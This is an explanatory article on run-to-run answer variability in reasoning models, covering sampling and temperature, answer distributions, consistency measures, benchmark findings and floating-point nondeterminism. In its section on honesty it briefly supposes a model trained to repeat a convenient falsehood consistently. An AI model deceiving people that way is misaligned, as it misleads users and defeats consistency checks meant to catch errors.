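# Run-to-run answer variability in reasoning models with long chains of thought

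## Runs, chains of thought and answer distributions

Run-to-run answer variability is a language model's tendency to give different final answers when asked the same question repeatedly with the same wording and settings. A run is one complete generation, from the question to the final answer. Many recent models write out their working at length before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. The chain of thought from one run is a trace. Two runs of the same question rarely produce the same long trace word for word, and sometimes their answers differ too.

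Anyone who scores models on tests has to account for run-to-run variability, since a single run may be lucky or unlucky. The variability also raises the philosophical question of whether a system that answers A in one run and B in the next believes either answer. Both issues depend on where the variation comes from, and understanding that requires knowing how a model produces text.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

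A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Bryn Mawr College's lecture slides *LLMs* (2025) describe generation as two repeated steps, in which the model computes the next token's probabilities from all the text so far and then draws one token from them. Each new token is added to the text before the steps repeat. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. A different draw near the beginning changes the text from which the model computes all later probabilities.

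Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable next token. Sampling instead picks each token with a chance equal to its probability. In a teaching example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France". Sampling from the full distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", because the thousands of unlikely tokens together have a fair amount of probability. Practitioners therefore often exclude the least likely tokens, e.g., with nucleus (top-p) sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the total probability.

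Temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The model assigns each token w a raw score s(w), and the probability at temperature T is

P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

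Setting the temperature to zero only partly removes the variation. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark built around repeated runs, still found variation under greedy decoding, and reports that commercial providers seldom guarantee identical behaviour from one call to the next. Some providers also fix the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted the error message from a request for 0.1, according to which the model accepted only the default value of 1.

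### Reasoning models and how developers train them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, give OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples and describe two stages. In the thinking stage, the model writes a draft that may try one approach, abandon it and try another. In the answer stage, it turns the draft into a final answer, sometimes with a short explanation.

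Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They collect tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding problem with tests. The model attempts each task several times, the checker marks each final answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token choices in successful runs become more probable and those in failed runs less so. Developers don't need to supply worked solutions. Smaller models often acquire the same habits by training on the outputs of a model that went through RLVR. The reward depends only on the final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that the validity of the trace does not affect it, so a muddled derivation that arrives at the right number earns as much as a clean one. One would also expect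 RLVR to narrow the spread of answers, since it favours any trace that ends in the accepted answer.

### The answer distribution

A model can produce many different traces for the same question, and a single run shows only one of them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a reasoning model computes by sampling from a distribution of possible chains of thought, and that reading one chain, or averaging over a handful, is not enough to support a claim about what caused the answer.

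The object to study is then the answer distribution, the probability of each final answer over all the runs that the model could produce for the question. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write it as a sum over traces. In slightly simplified notation, for a question q, an answer a and traces z,

P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) × P(a | q, z).

The probability that a run ends in answer a is a sum over all possible traces, where each term is the probability that the model writes the trace multiplied by the probability that it then gives a. Most of an answer's probability can come from many traces that are each very unlikely. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that this sum differs from the probability the model would give to a if it had to answer without thinking.

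Measuring variability between runs requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. This is easy for arithmetic, since a program can treat "18" and "18.0" as one answer. It is harder for code or proofs. Arzhantsev and colleagues observe that two programs may implement the same algorithm with different names and control flow, so a naive count would overstate disagreement.

Nobody can compute the sum for a real question, but a toy example shows how it behaves. In this example, a model can write only three traces for a question. The first has probability 0.5 and always ends in answer A. The second has probability 0.25 and always ends in B. The third also has probability 0.25 and ends in A four times out of five. The probability of A is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for B. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this,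 0.04 comes from the third trace, the only one that can end in either answer. The other 0.17, about four fifths, comes from differences between traces.

Real models seem to resemble the toy, in that a finished trace usually leaves little doubt about the answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this by cutting traces off after 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of their length, adding a sentence that forced a conclusion, and sampling eight answers at each cut. The spread of answers shrank along the chain and was low at the end, for wrong final answers as much as for right ones. Singal's *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives more indirect evidence by comparing two versions of a Qwen model that answers questions about images, one with a chain of thought and one without. Uncertainty at the answer token was a very good guide to which "yes" answers were mistaken in the version without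 a chain of thought, but no better than chance in the other. Singal's explanation is that the chain had already settled the answer. However, the uncertainty remained informative in a GLM model of similar size, and all of Singal's models were small and used greedy decoding.

There are exceptions within models as well. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) includes among its categories the "stochastic miss", where the correct answer leads at the end of the trace but the run comes out wrong, and the "fragile success", where the reverse happens. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying figure. It appended a fixed cue asking for the final answer to completed traces and compared the result with the run's original answer. The two matched for 87.6 percent of correct traces but only 24.7 percent of incorrect ones. A good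 part of the mismatch probably reflects the changed way of asking, rather than wrong traces leaving the answer unsettled. The cue cuts out any further working the model would have done in its answer stage, and in one test, with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the match rate was only 77 percent even with greedy decoding both times, which removes nearly all randomness. With that qualification, it is reasonable to look for most run-to-run variation between traces rather than after them.

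### A question answered 70/30

Suppose a model gives answer A to a question with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. The modal answer, meaning the most frequent one over repeated runs, is A. Two fresh runs both give A with probability 0.49 and both give B with probability 0.09, so run-to-run agreement is 0.58. The other 42 percent of the time, the two runs give different answers, even though the model's parameters and the prompt are the same. Someone who gets B on the first run and asks again will get A 70 percent of the time. The chance that ten runs all give the same answer is below 3 percent.

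A reasoning model can give different answers when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a résumé and a job description and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview, running each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts chosen for their variable answers, the model recommended an interview in an average of 46.3 percent of runs. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) ran 1,000 test questions 16 times each. All 16 runs agreed on 457 questions, and the two leading answers were within two votes of each other on 90.

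### Three readings of the split

On the *noise reading*, the model's reasoning supports one answer, A, and the B runs are accidents. A sampling step outside the network draws tokens partly by chance, so a long chain of thought has many opportunities to go wrong. If a solution takes 100 steps and any slip spoils the result, a slip rate of roughly 0.36 percent per step produces a wrong answer in 30 runs out of 100. A model that gets 99.6 percent of its steps right is hardly confused about the question. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls the typical case a "near miss", a chain that follows the same plan as a correct one and agrees with it on most intermediate quantities but contains, say, one arithmetic slip.

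On the *methods reading*, the model has more than one reasonable way to approach the question, and these give different answers, so the B runs contain no error. For example, when the question is how many days a conference lasts from 3 March to 10 March, one trace subtracts the dates and gets 7, and another counts both the first and last days and gets 8. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a study of where uncertainty in language models arises, describes distinct but plausible reasoning paths that end in different answers. On this reading, chance decides which method a run starts with, and the method then determines the answer fairly reliably.

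On the *no-settled-belief reading*, the model has no answer before the run begins and forms one only as it writes the trace, so the 0.7 describes a process that produces text, not an opinion. The résumé case lends this some plausibility. Whether a middling candidate deserves an interview has no answer key, and Macar and colleagues found that particular kinds of sentence, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, pushed the decision one way or the other across many traces. The verdict depended in part on which considerations came up in a run. A 70/30 split also differs from 70 percent confidence in A, although *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) belongs to a line of research that uses variation across samples to estimate uncertainty. A person who is 70 percent sure of A, when asked for a best answer, says A every time, perhaps with a caveat,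 whereas a model with a 70/30 split gives B in three runs out of ten and may well do so without a caveat.

Counting the answers from a hundred runs of the question will not distinguish the readings. Independent runs behave like draws from an urn, so every reading predicts about 70 As with a standard deviation of 4.6, which usually means between 61 and 79. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested the urn model on continuations resampled from points inside a trace, using two small models and multiple-choice questions. It found that the error in the estimated shares shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. More runs therefore make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but do not explain why the share is 0.7.

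The three readings predict different traces. If the noise reading is right, most of the hundred traces follow one plan, and a careful reader can find the step where each B trace went wrong. If that step is corrected and the model continues from there, it should usually arrive at A. Slips should also produce varied wrong answers, such as 14 in one run and 41 in another, so thirty runs that all give the same B need some further explanation, such as a question that makes one mistake especially likely or a format that offers only two options. If the methods reading is right, the traces fall into two groups, with near-perfect agreement inside each. A checker finds no error in the B group, and telling the model to use one method almost eliminates the split. If the no-settled-belief reading is right, the traces don't divide this cleanly. The same considerations appear in A and B traces with different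 weight, and a small change in wording that should be irrelevant could move the share of A from 70 to 50 percent.

Lowering the temperature is of limited help in telling whether the B answers come from slips or from a rival method. It should reduce slips, but it should also favour the more probable opening and the method that goes with it, so the share of A should rise under either explanation. A single question may also mix the two, with twenty of the thirty B runs due to a rival method and ten to slips.

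### What a changed answer has to do with honesty

People often take a changed answer as a sign that a model does not believe what it says. They reason the same way about human speakers, because beliefs do not normally change within a minute. If a speaker answers the same question differently a minute later, at least one of the answers did not reflect a belief. Yu and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, which applies a related idea by sampling several responses and using the consistency between them to detect hallucinations, or made-up content. But detecting made-up content is a narrower aim than detecting insincerity, and moving from the first to the second requires assuming that the model holds a single belief that each run reports.

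That assumption fails for a different reason under each reading of the split. If the B runs are noise, the model may well hold the belief and fail to report it correctly three times in ten, which makes those runs mistakes, not lies. If the model uses two methods, a run that answers 8 and a run that answers 7 may both accurately state what their own working produced. If the model has no settled belief, the suspicion is half right, because the model did not believe A but was not concealing a belief in B either. The fair complaint would then be that it sounded confident without a stable belief. In all three cases, a test that asks twice and flags any contradiction would flag the 70/30 model in 42 percent of trials.

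Consistent answers across runs do not rule out error or deception. In Yu and colleagues' data, 243 of the 7,485 responses from unanimous sets of eight runs were wrong. These appear to be errors rather than deceptions, but a model trained to repeat a convenient falsehood would also give the same answer every time.

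## How much answers differ between runs

Researchers measure how much answers vary in several ways, including the share of runs that give the most common answer and the rate of agreement between runs. Studies that use different measures can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Measures for a single question

Let p(a) be the probability of answer a. The share of the modal answer is the largest p(a), and run-to-run agreement is Σ p(a)². Entropy is Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)) and measures, in bits, how hard the answer is to predict. It is 0 when every run gives the same answer and 1 when two answers each have probability 1/2. Three invented distributions show how the measures can differ.

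| Answer distribution | Share of modal answer | Run-to-run agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 70% A, thirty other answers at 1% each | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.35 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The share of the modal answer ignores how the remaining runs are distributed, so it is the same whether A has one strong rival or thirty weak ones. This loses useful information, because the scatter of the wrong answers helps to tell slips from other causes. Agreement is lower with thirty weak rivals than with one strong one, but it is almost the same as for an even split with no leading answer. Entropy separates all three cases, but it depends heavily on rare answers, most of which a handful of runs will miss. Small samples also inflate the modal share. If two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one in a sample of ten runs has an expected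 share of 62 percent. Agreement has no such bias if it is calculated by counting matching pairs of runs, so it is the safer choice when runs are few.

Many studies instead measure whether all or nearly all runs agree. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine runs gave the same letter. They chose nine because a model that gives one answer 99 percent of the time will almost always pass. But a model that gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time still passes about 74 percent of the time, although two of its runs disagree nearly one time in five. Unanimity also becomes less likely as runs are added, so rates of unanimous agreement over three runs and over twenty are not comparable.

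Correcting for chance agreement can also mislead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which gave models each scenario five times, used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If a model answers 100 prompts five times each and picks the same option 499 times out of 500, two runs of the same prompt agree 99.6 percent of the time. Two answers drawn at random from the whole set agree just as often, so α is 0. Something similar happened on the benchmark's proliferation scenarios, where DeepSeek's α values were slightly negative although every model was unanimous on at least 97 percent of prompts.

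None of these measures would flag the unanimous wrong answers in Yu and colleagues' data, and there are more extreme cases. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated queries typically gave identical lists, some of which had no gene in common with the list from a standard statistics program. In Pinhanez and colleagues' data, BioMistral-7B, a small model fine-tuned on medical text, gave consistent answers to 75 percent of a set of medical exam questions at temperature 0.3, and about two thirds of those consistent answers were wrong.

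### Equal scores, unequal stability

Benchmark results are usually reported as the share of questions the model gets right, so the natural measure of variability is the standard deviation of that score over repeated runs. The standard deviation can be small even when many individual answers change.

Two models can both average 60 on a test of 100 questions but differ in how often correctness changes between runs. If one model has a 0.6 chance of being right on each question, correctness changes between two runs on 48 percent of questions on average (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the other is always right on 60 questions and always wrong on the other 40, correctness never changes.

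The changes largely cancel in the score, since about 24 questions go from right to wrong and about 24 go the other way. What remains is a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and even that shrinks as the test grows, to 1.5 points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 with 10,000, while the 48 percent stays where it is. More generally, let p_i be the chance of being right on question i of N, and suppose that outcomes on different questions are independent. Then

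variance of the score = (1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

share of questions that change between two runs = (2/N) Σ p_i(1 − p_i),

so the second quantity is 2N times the first. A standard deviation of one point on a 1,000-question benchmark looks reassuring, but it corresponds to changes on 20 percent of the questions.

Real models show the same gap between stable average scores and inconsistent individual answers. Pinhanez and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B ten times at temperature 0.7 on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Its accuracy was 52 percent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, yet it answered only 25 percent of the questions consistently. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), ten model deployments each attempted 28 particle-physics software tasks five times. The standard deviation of the mean score averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of the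 280 deployment-task pairs switched between pass and fail. Partial credit contributes to the gap here, because changing one crucial field can turn a pass into a fail while barely changing the mean score.

Variation between runs is often concentrated in a minority of questions. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across repeats, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that varied. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, can hide this inconsistency because it rises with k even when the model is unreliable. At a success rate of 0.6 per run, pass@3 is 0.94, but the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.22.

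Marking answers only as right or wrong also hides changes from one wrong answer to another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that, on two mathematics tests, stronger models and reasoning variants were more consistent in whether they were right, but the values they gave still varied noticeably. The study reworded questions instead of repeating them exactly, but the same point applies to exact repeats.

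### ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, measures the spread of scores across repeated runs on six tasks. These are the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, programming problems (HumanEval), questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA), college science problems (SciBench), a sample from the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, and sonnets that must include three given words. One part of the study gave 12 models the same direct prompts. The other tested ten reasoning strategies, or procedures for using a model, on a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not a reasoning model. The strategies ranged from asking directly, through sampling several chains of thought and taking a vote, to searching a tree of partial solutions. The design called for 30 runs of each combination, though some have only 10 or 20. The median 95 percent confidence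 interval for a score was about 5 points wide after 3 runs and under 2 points after 30.

The study's best-known figures are two win rates on HotpotQA. ReAct, a strategy that alternates reasoning with document lookups, outscored its nearest competitor, Fleet of Agents, in 77 percent of run pairs, and the model o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88 percent. Comparing one run of each strategy would fail to show ReAct ahead nearly one time in four. If scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the average gap between the two strategies is about one standard deviation of a single run, and averaging five runs of each would raise ReAct's win rate to about 95 percent.

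ReasonBENCH defines Run Noise to compare the spread across tasks. It rescales the scores on each task by the mean and standard deviation of all systems' scores on that task. A system's Run Noise is the variance of its rescaled scores across runs, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Mean score | Run Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.62 | 0.89 |
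| GPT-5 mini | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| o4-mini | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.45 | 1.18 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.35 | 3.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.23 | 3.40 |

Better models mostly vary less between runs. Among the ten strategies, the one that samples several chains and takes a vote had the highest Run Noise, which is surprising because one would expect voting to steady the answer. The ranking is more reliable than the magnitudes. Under the stated definition, Run Noise should average no more than about 1 across the systems that set the scale, but the values for the strategies average 3.2, and elsewhere the appendix gives a range of only 0.029 across models. The two sets of figures probably differ because of some unstated rescaling. Some of the noise also comes from grading,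 since another language model, o3-mini, grades the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and its grades can vary too.

ReasonBENCH also splits the variance of individual question scores into parts. Task, system, question, their interactions and token usage explain roughly three quarters of it. The repeat effect, which arises when some runs score better than others across a whole task, accounts for 0.6 percent in the comparison of models and 1.2 percent in the comparison of strategies. About a quarter remains unexplained (26.7 and 24.8 percent, respectively).

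Answers can change often between runs even when the repeat effect is only 0.6 percent. The repeat effect measures whether a whole run was good or bad, and independent changes on separate questions mostly cancel within a run. For the model with a 0.6 chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, all the variance comes from chance within runs. Its expected repeat effect is still only about 1 percent, because the average of 100 outcomes has a hundredth of the variance of a single one. The other 99 percent would count as unexplained. ReasonBENCH's tasks have 50 to 109 questions, so changes in correctness between runs should also end up mostly in the unexplained quarter.

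The 12 models average a score of about 0.5, so right-or-wrong outcomes have a total variance of about 0.25. If reruns accounted for all of the unexplained 26.7 percent, the average variance within a question would be 0.067, and two runs would differ in correctness on about 13 percent of questions. The true figure may be lower than this rough estimate, since the unexplained share can include other sources of variance. ReasonBENCH leaves the analysis within single questions to future work.

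Like greedy decoding, better prompts and answer extraction had little effect on the spread. They raised the scores of all ten strategies but left the confidence intervals about as wide as before. Greater reasoning effort raised the cost without reliably changing quality or spread. Results did vary less with larger models than with smaller ones from the same family. On Game of 24, three search strategies also varied less when an exact check of intermediate steps replaced the model's own estimate.

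### Similar text and identical answers

A study of health questions seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, taken from Reddit discussions, 30 times each at temperature 1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of responses to the same question. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. The reported averages were 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash, and they describe both chatbots as semantically stable sources on H5N1.

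The study rescaled these numbers by replacing each similarity S with (S + 1)/2, so two unrelated texts would score 0.5. On the original scale, the averages are 0.864 and 0.936, and GPT-5's lowest-scoring question scores 0.74 instead of 0.87. That is still fairly high, but the study has no baseline for comparison, such as the similarity between responses to two different bird flu questions, or between a "yes" and a "no" to the same one.

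The missing baseline matters because GPT-5's responses averaged 1,586 tokens. Two long responses on whether H5N1 can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding will cover much the same evidence and precautions even if one concludes that it can and the other that it probably can't. The main analysis also removed common function words before computing embeddings, and standard lists of such words usually include "not". The authors repeated the analysis with those words left in, but they never extracted and compared the final answers. The similarity figures therefore show that the runs have similar content, but not how often they agree on the yes-or-no questions. Open questions, such as why the virus kills some species and not others, have no single final answer to compare, so similarity of content is a reasonable measure for them.

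A trace that ends in a wrong answer can match a correct one almost line for line. Successful runs can also differ from one another. *AutoformBench* (2026), in which models write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, describes runs that proved the same theorem by the same main argument but with markedly different code. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates outcome consistency, whether an agent succeeds or fails each time, from trajectory consistency, whether it takes similar steps.

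Open-ended output can also look stable or unstable depending on what is compared. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models summarise customer feedback as a set of themes and measured how much of the set changed between runs. On this measure, where 0 means no change, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706. Fable's score rose from 0.552 to 0.726 when the number of feedback records increased from 100 to 5,000. Some of this variation may come from grouping the same complaints differently, but a company tracking its main complaints from month to month would still see them change even if the feedback did not.

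### Models released in 2026

Most of the detailed figures above come from old or small models, and Pinhanez and colleagues' models answered with a single letter, so those results are weak evidence about long chains of thought. Larger models tend to be more consistent. On MMLU-Redux at temperature 0.7, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was consistent on 62 percent of questions and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 96 percent. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent identical prompts twice and found agreement of 93.7 percent for GPT-5, 75.1 percent for GPT-5-mini and 78.0 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, reached 96.4 percent on the same task, so reasoning training does not guarantee stability.

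Studies of recent models usually run each question three times. AutoformBench repeated 72 problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) repeated 20 simulated systems whose hidden equations agents had to work out by buying experiments. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) had models extract 25 claims from technical datasheets. To compare the three studies, the last column of the table below estimates how often two runs of the same question differ in success or failure. The estimate is two thirds of the share of questions whose result changed, because a question with a two-to-one split differs in two of its three pairs of runs.

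| Model | Source | Successes in each run | Same outcome in all three | Changes between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *AutoformBench* | 43, 44, 43 of 72 | 69 of 72 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ji and colleagues | 11, 13, 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ji and colleagues | 9, 8, 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | *Fidelity Is Not Enough* | 23, 19, 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 32% |

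GPT-6 Astra's total changed by only two systems between runs, but 8 of its 20 outcomes differed, so even the newest models can have steady scores and unsteady answers. Qwen's figure may not reflect the model's reasoning alone. Many of its failures were runs that ended without submitting anything, which the study traces to a clash between the model's reasoning mode and the software serving it. With reasoning switched off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24 of the 25 claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 every time.

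The range from 3 to 32 percent probably reflects differences between tasks more than differences between models. Outcomes vary with p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, so they vary most on questions the model gets right about half the time and not at all on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. As models improve, they succeed on most of a given benchmark and their results on it become more stable, while a harder benchmark takes its place. The specific percentages measured on older models therefore don't carry over to newer ones.

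On research mathematics questions near the limit of their ability, models often succeed in some runs and fail in others. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 20 attempts at each of 100 questions. GPT-5.5 was correct in 52 percent of runs but solved 75 questions at least once, so it succeeded on about 70 percent of its attempts at those 75. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct in 15 percent of runs and solved 44 questions at least once, 19 of them in no more than three of the 20 attempts. Not all of this variation is a change of answer, since roughly a third of both models' runs produced no answer. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the questions with web search and code execution, but in a single run, so this result doesn't show how repeatable its answers are. Two of the four questions that no model solved in September had already been solved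 by weaker models with 20 attempts each.

Three runs can also miss variation that affects a whole run at once. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 30 flawed problems, and it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs. In another run about a day later, it rejected 12. If chance acted independently on each problem, the number rejected would have a standard deviation of less than 2, so a drop this large needs a cause common to the whole run. The study could not determine whether the provider had changed the model or Opus 5 varies more than the first three runs had shown.

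## What counts as noise in a long chain of thought

If the variation on the 70/30 question is noise, the thirty runs that answered B are accidents. But language model researchers use "noise" to mean at least three different things, and evidence of one does not establish the others.

### Triggers, slips and scatter

A trigger is the random event that makes two runs diverge, such as a different sampled token or a rounding error. A slip is a mistake in carrying out a method, such as a dropped minus sign. Scatter is any variation between runs that averaging would remove.

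If one trace begins "We know that" and another "We have that", but both then do the same algebra and reach 18, a trigger has acted without causing a slip or any scatter in the answers. A slip can also occur without a trigger. If a model always picks the most probable token on a machine whose arithmetic repeats exactly, and its working drops a minus sign, every run drops the same one. All the runs then give the same wrong answer, so averaging them does not remove the error. Estimates often show scatter without slips. A model asked how much paint a house needs might assume slightly different wall heights in different runs, do the arithmetic correctly each time, and answer 45, 50 and 55 litres.

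Runs with the same prompt and settings would be identical unless something triggered a difference. But averaging their answers also removes variation that nobody would call error. If 70 percent of runs on the conference question answer 7 days and the rest answer 8, each by its own valid method, the average is 7.3 days, which is wrong by either method.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured both random scatter and changes that averaging does not remove. They tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models trained on R1's outputs, on two years of AIME (a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year) and on GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions). Each model answered each question 64 times. When they reran the whole evaluation with identical settings, the average scores moved by between 0 and 1.4 points. When they changed the order of the options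 on GPQA Diamond, or the position of the correct one, most scores moved by more than 5 points. Averaging over 64 runs had removed most of the scatter, but averaging over more runs would not remove an effect of option order.

The same study fixed the sampler's seed, the number that determines its sequence of random draws. With 16 repeats for each of 16 seeds, scores differed far more between seeds than between the two 64-run evaluations. Much of that gap is expected because a fixed seed makes the sampler repeat its draws, so 16 repeats are closer to 16 copies of one run than to an average of 16 runs. More surprisingly, fixing the seed did not always make the results repeat. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the scores in 44 of 48 combinations of seed and test did not settle before the sixteenth and last repeat, so something other than the sampler must have been varying.

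### How rounding can change a token

The most likely cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning the result depends on how the terms are grouped.

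Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, attributes varying outputs to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The routines on a graphics processor (GPU) split long sums between cores differently for different batch sizes, so the partial sums combine in a different order and round differently. The post argues that a common explanation, that a GPU does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The server would produce the same outputs if all its users sent the same requests again, but a single user cannot arrange that. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL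 Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to batch size.

These rounding differences slightly shift the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities. The shift usually has no effect because the top token is well ahead. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, however, the shift can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and every later step continues from different text.

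*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such reversal in a model using BF16, a 16-bit number format. On one system setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. These probabilities imply a score difference of 0.125 on the first setup and a tie on the second. BF16 can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a single rounding step probably explains the change.

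Ties of this kind are common at the point where texts diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's greedy outputs in BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, on 100 arithmetic word problems. The texts differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two token scores were exactly equal in BF16 at the step the study measured. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 5.9.

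Thinking Machines Lab also asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response, and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a server took 42 seconds with the best version of these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. The alternative is to stop batching requests as they arrive, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues say in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces how much work a server can do.

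### Why length amplifies small differences

Suppose that at each token there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that two runs, identical so far, choose differently. If the chances are independent, the probability that the runs have diverged within n tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This is 1 percent for a short answer of 100 tokens, 10 percent for 1,000 tokens, and 63 percent for 10,000 tokens. At 30,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models can reach on hard problems, it is 95 percent.

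The true divergence rate per token varies with the text and can be much higher. No single text made up more than 7.8 percent of the Feynman responses, so two random responses matched at most 7.8 percent of the time. If divergence were equally likely at each of 1,000 tokens, the chance per token would have to be at least 1 in 400, but no responses diverged in the first 102 tokens. Runs diverge even sooner with ordinary sampling. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, two sampled runs choose differently at that step about 2 percent of the time. Length therefore matters most at temperature zero, since long sampled traces nearly always diverge early.

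Most divergences leave the answer unchanged. If each run behaves like a fresh draw after the divergence, the probability that two runs give different answers is the probability that they diverge multiplied by the probability that two independent runs disagree. For a 10,000-token trace, that is 0.63 × 0.42, or about 26 percent, on the 70/30 question, and between 2 and 3 percent on a question that the model answers the same way 98 percent of the time.

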